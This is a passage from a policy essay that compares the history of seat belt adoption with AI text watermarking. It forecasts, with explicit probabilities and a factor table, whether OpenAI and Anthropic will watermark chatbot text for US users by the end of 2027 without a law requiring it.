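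Seat belts also support the idea that people pay for safety when they bear the harm. In a 1963 survey by Automotive Fleet, 65% of company and government fleet cars had belts, compared with an estimated 7.2% of all cars on the road. Businesses depend on their salesmen and are harmed when they lose one in a crash. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because only 90 of the 211 fleets replied, and fleets that cared about safety may have been more likely to reply.

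The law had to change seat belt use as well as installation. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* estimates that all car safety technologies together saved fewer than 1,000 lives a year before the federal standards. The number reached about 4,800 in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, after states began requiring people to wear their belts. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to 86% in 2012.

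A law can put a watermark in every AI answer and still achieve little if the people who need to check a text don't have a detector they can use.

The comparison with seat belts is limited in an important way, because a belt protects the person who pays for the car, while a text watermark mainly protects people who read what a customer has written with a chatbot. Carmakers could therefore hope to sell belts as a benefit to the buyer, but chatbot companies have much less chance of selling watermarks that way. Voluntary adoption should be harder for text watermarks than it was for belts, whose factory installation had reached only about 20% when state laws were beginning to spread.

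### A forecast for text watermarks in the United States

Google and Anthropic already mark text for American users, but OpenAI doesn't by default. It is unclear whether OpenAI will turn on a text watermark by default for ordinary ChatGPT users in the United States by 31 December 2027 without an American law requiring it.

| Factor | Situation in the United States | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
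| Noticed cost | Users fear false accusations and exposure | OpenAI will wait |
| Large direct cost | Small, since OpenAI has already built the watermark | Little obstacle to shipping |
| Harm to the company | Most of the harm falls on teachers, readers and others | OpenAI will wait |
| Rivals have it | Google and Anthropic do | Less reason to fear losing users, though this has predicted little so far |
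| Law or lawsuit | California's marking law leaves out text, and victims would find it hard to sue | Little pressure to ship |
| Verifiable | OpenAI restricts its detector | Little public credit for shipping |

The best predictor of whether a safeguard needs a law has been how much it protects the company from harm, and here that factor suggests a law will be needed. Direct cost and rivals point towards voluntary adoption, but neither has predicted it well. Of the five safeguards in the table that did little to protect the company, two shipped without a law. That 40% rate is too high to use as a starting estimate because the table leaves out safeguards that never shipped.

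Rijo reports that OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", which also lowers the chance of adoption without a law, though "at launch" leaves room for a change. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, which could help other companies adopt a common method and reduce the advantage of leaving their text unmarked.

Whether OpenAI extends the watermark to Americans depends largely on whether it finds that it loses users in the EU. This estimate assumes a 60% chance that it finds little loss there and a 30% chance that it would then extend the watermark, which contributes 18 percentage points. It also assumes a 40% chance that OpenAI finds a serious loss and a 5% chance that it would extend the watermark anyway, which adds 2 points, for a total of 20%. These inputs are judgements, but stating them lets readers see where they disagree. A reader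 who thinks OpenAI would extend the watermark half the time if it found little loss would get 32%.

Anthropic's watermark is a different case because American users already have it, and the company would have to remove it. There is perhaps a 60% chance that new Claude models will still mark text by default in the United States at the end of 2027. Apparently few customers left over the watermark, and keeping one system is simpler. But OpenAI has already limited its default by region, so Anthropic may find a way to do the same.

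If a large US state passed a law requiring text watermarks, with a penalty and a fixed date, the chance that OpenAI would comply by that date should rise to about 90%. OpenAI would probably ship the watermark in the last few months before the deadline, as it did with its image detector.

Events with a 20% probability happen one time in five, so one surprise wouldn't refute a 20% forecast. But it would count strongly against the reasoning behind the forecast if OpenAI turned the watermark on for Americans while no state or federal bill on text was close to passing, especially if its European figures had shown that users disliked it. So would Anthropic announcing that it could now limit its watermark to the EU and choosing to keep it on everywhere. Either company would then be accepting a drawback that users notice, mostly to benefit strangers, without a law requiring it.
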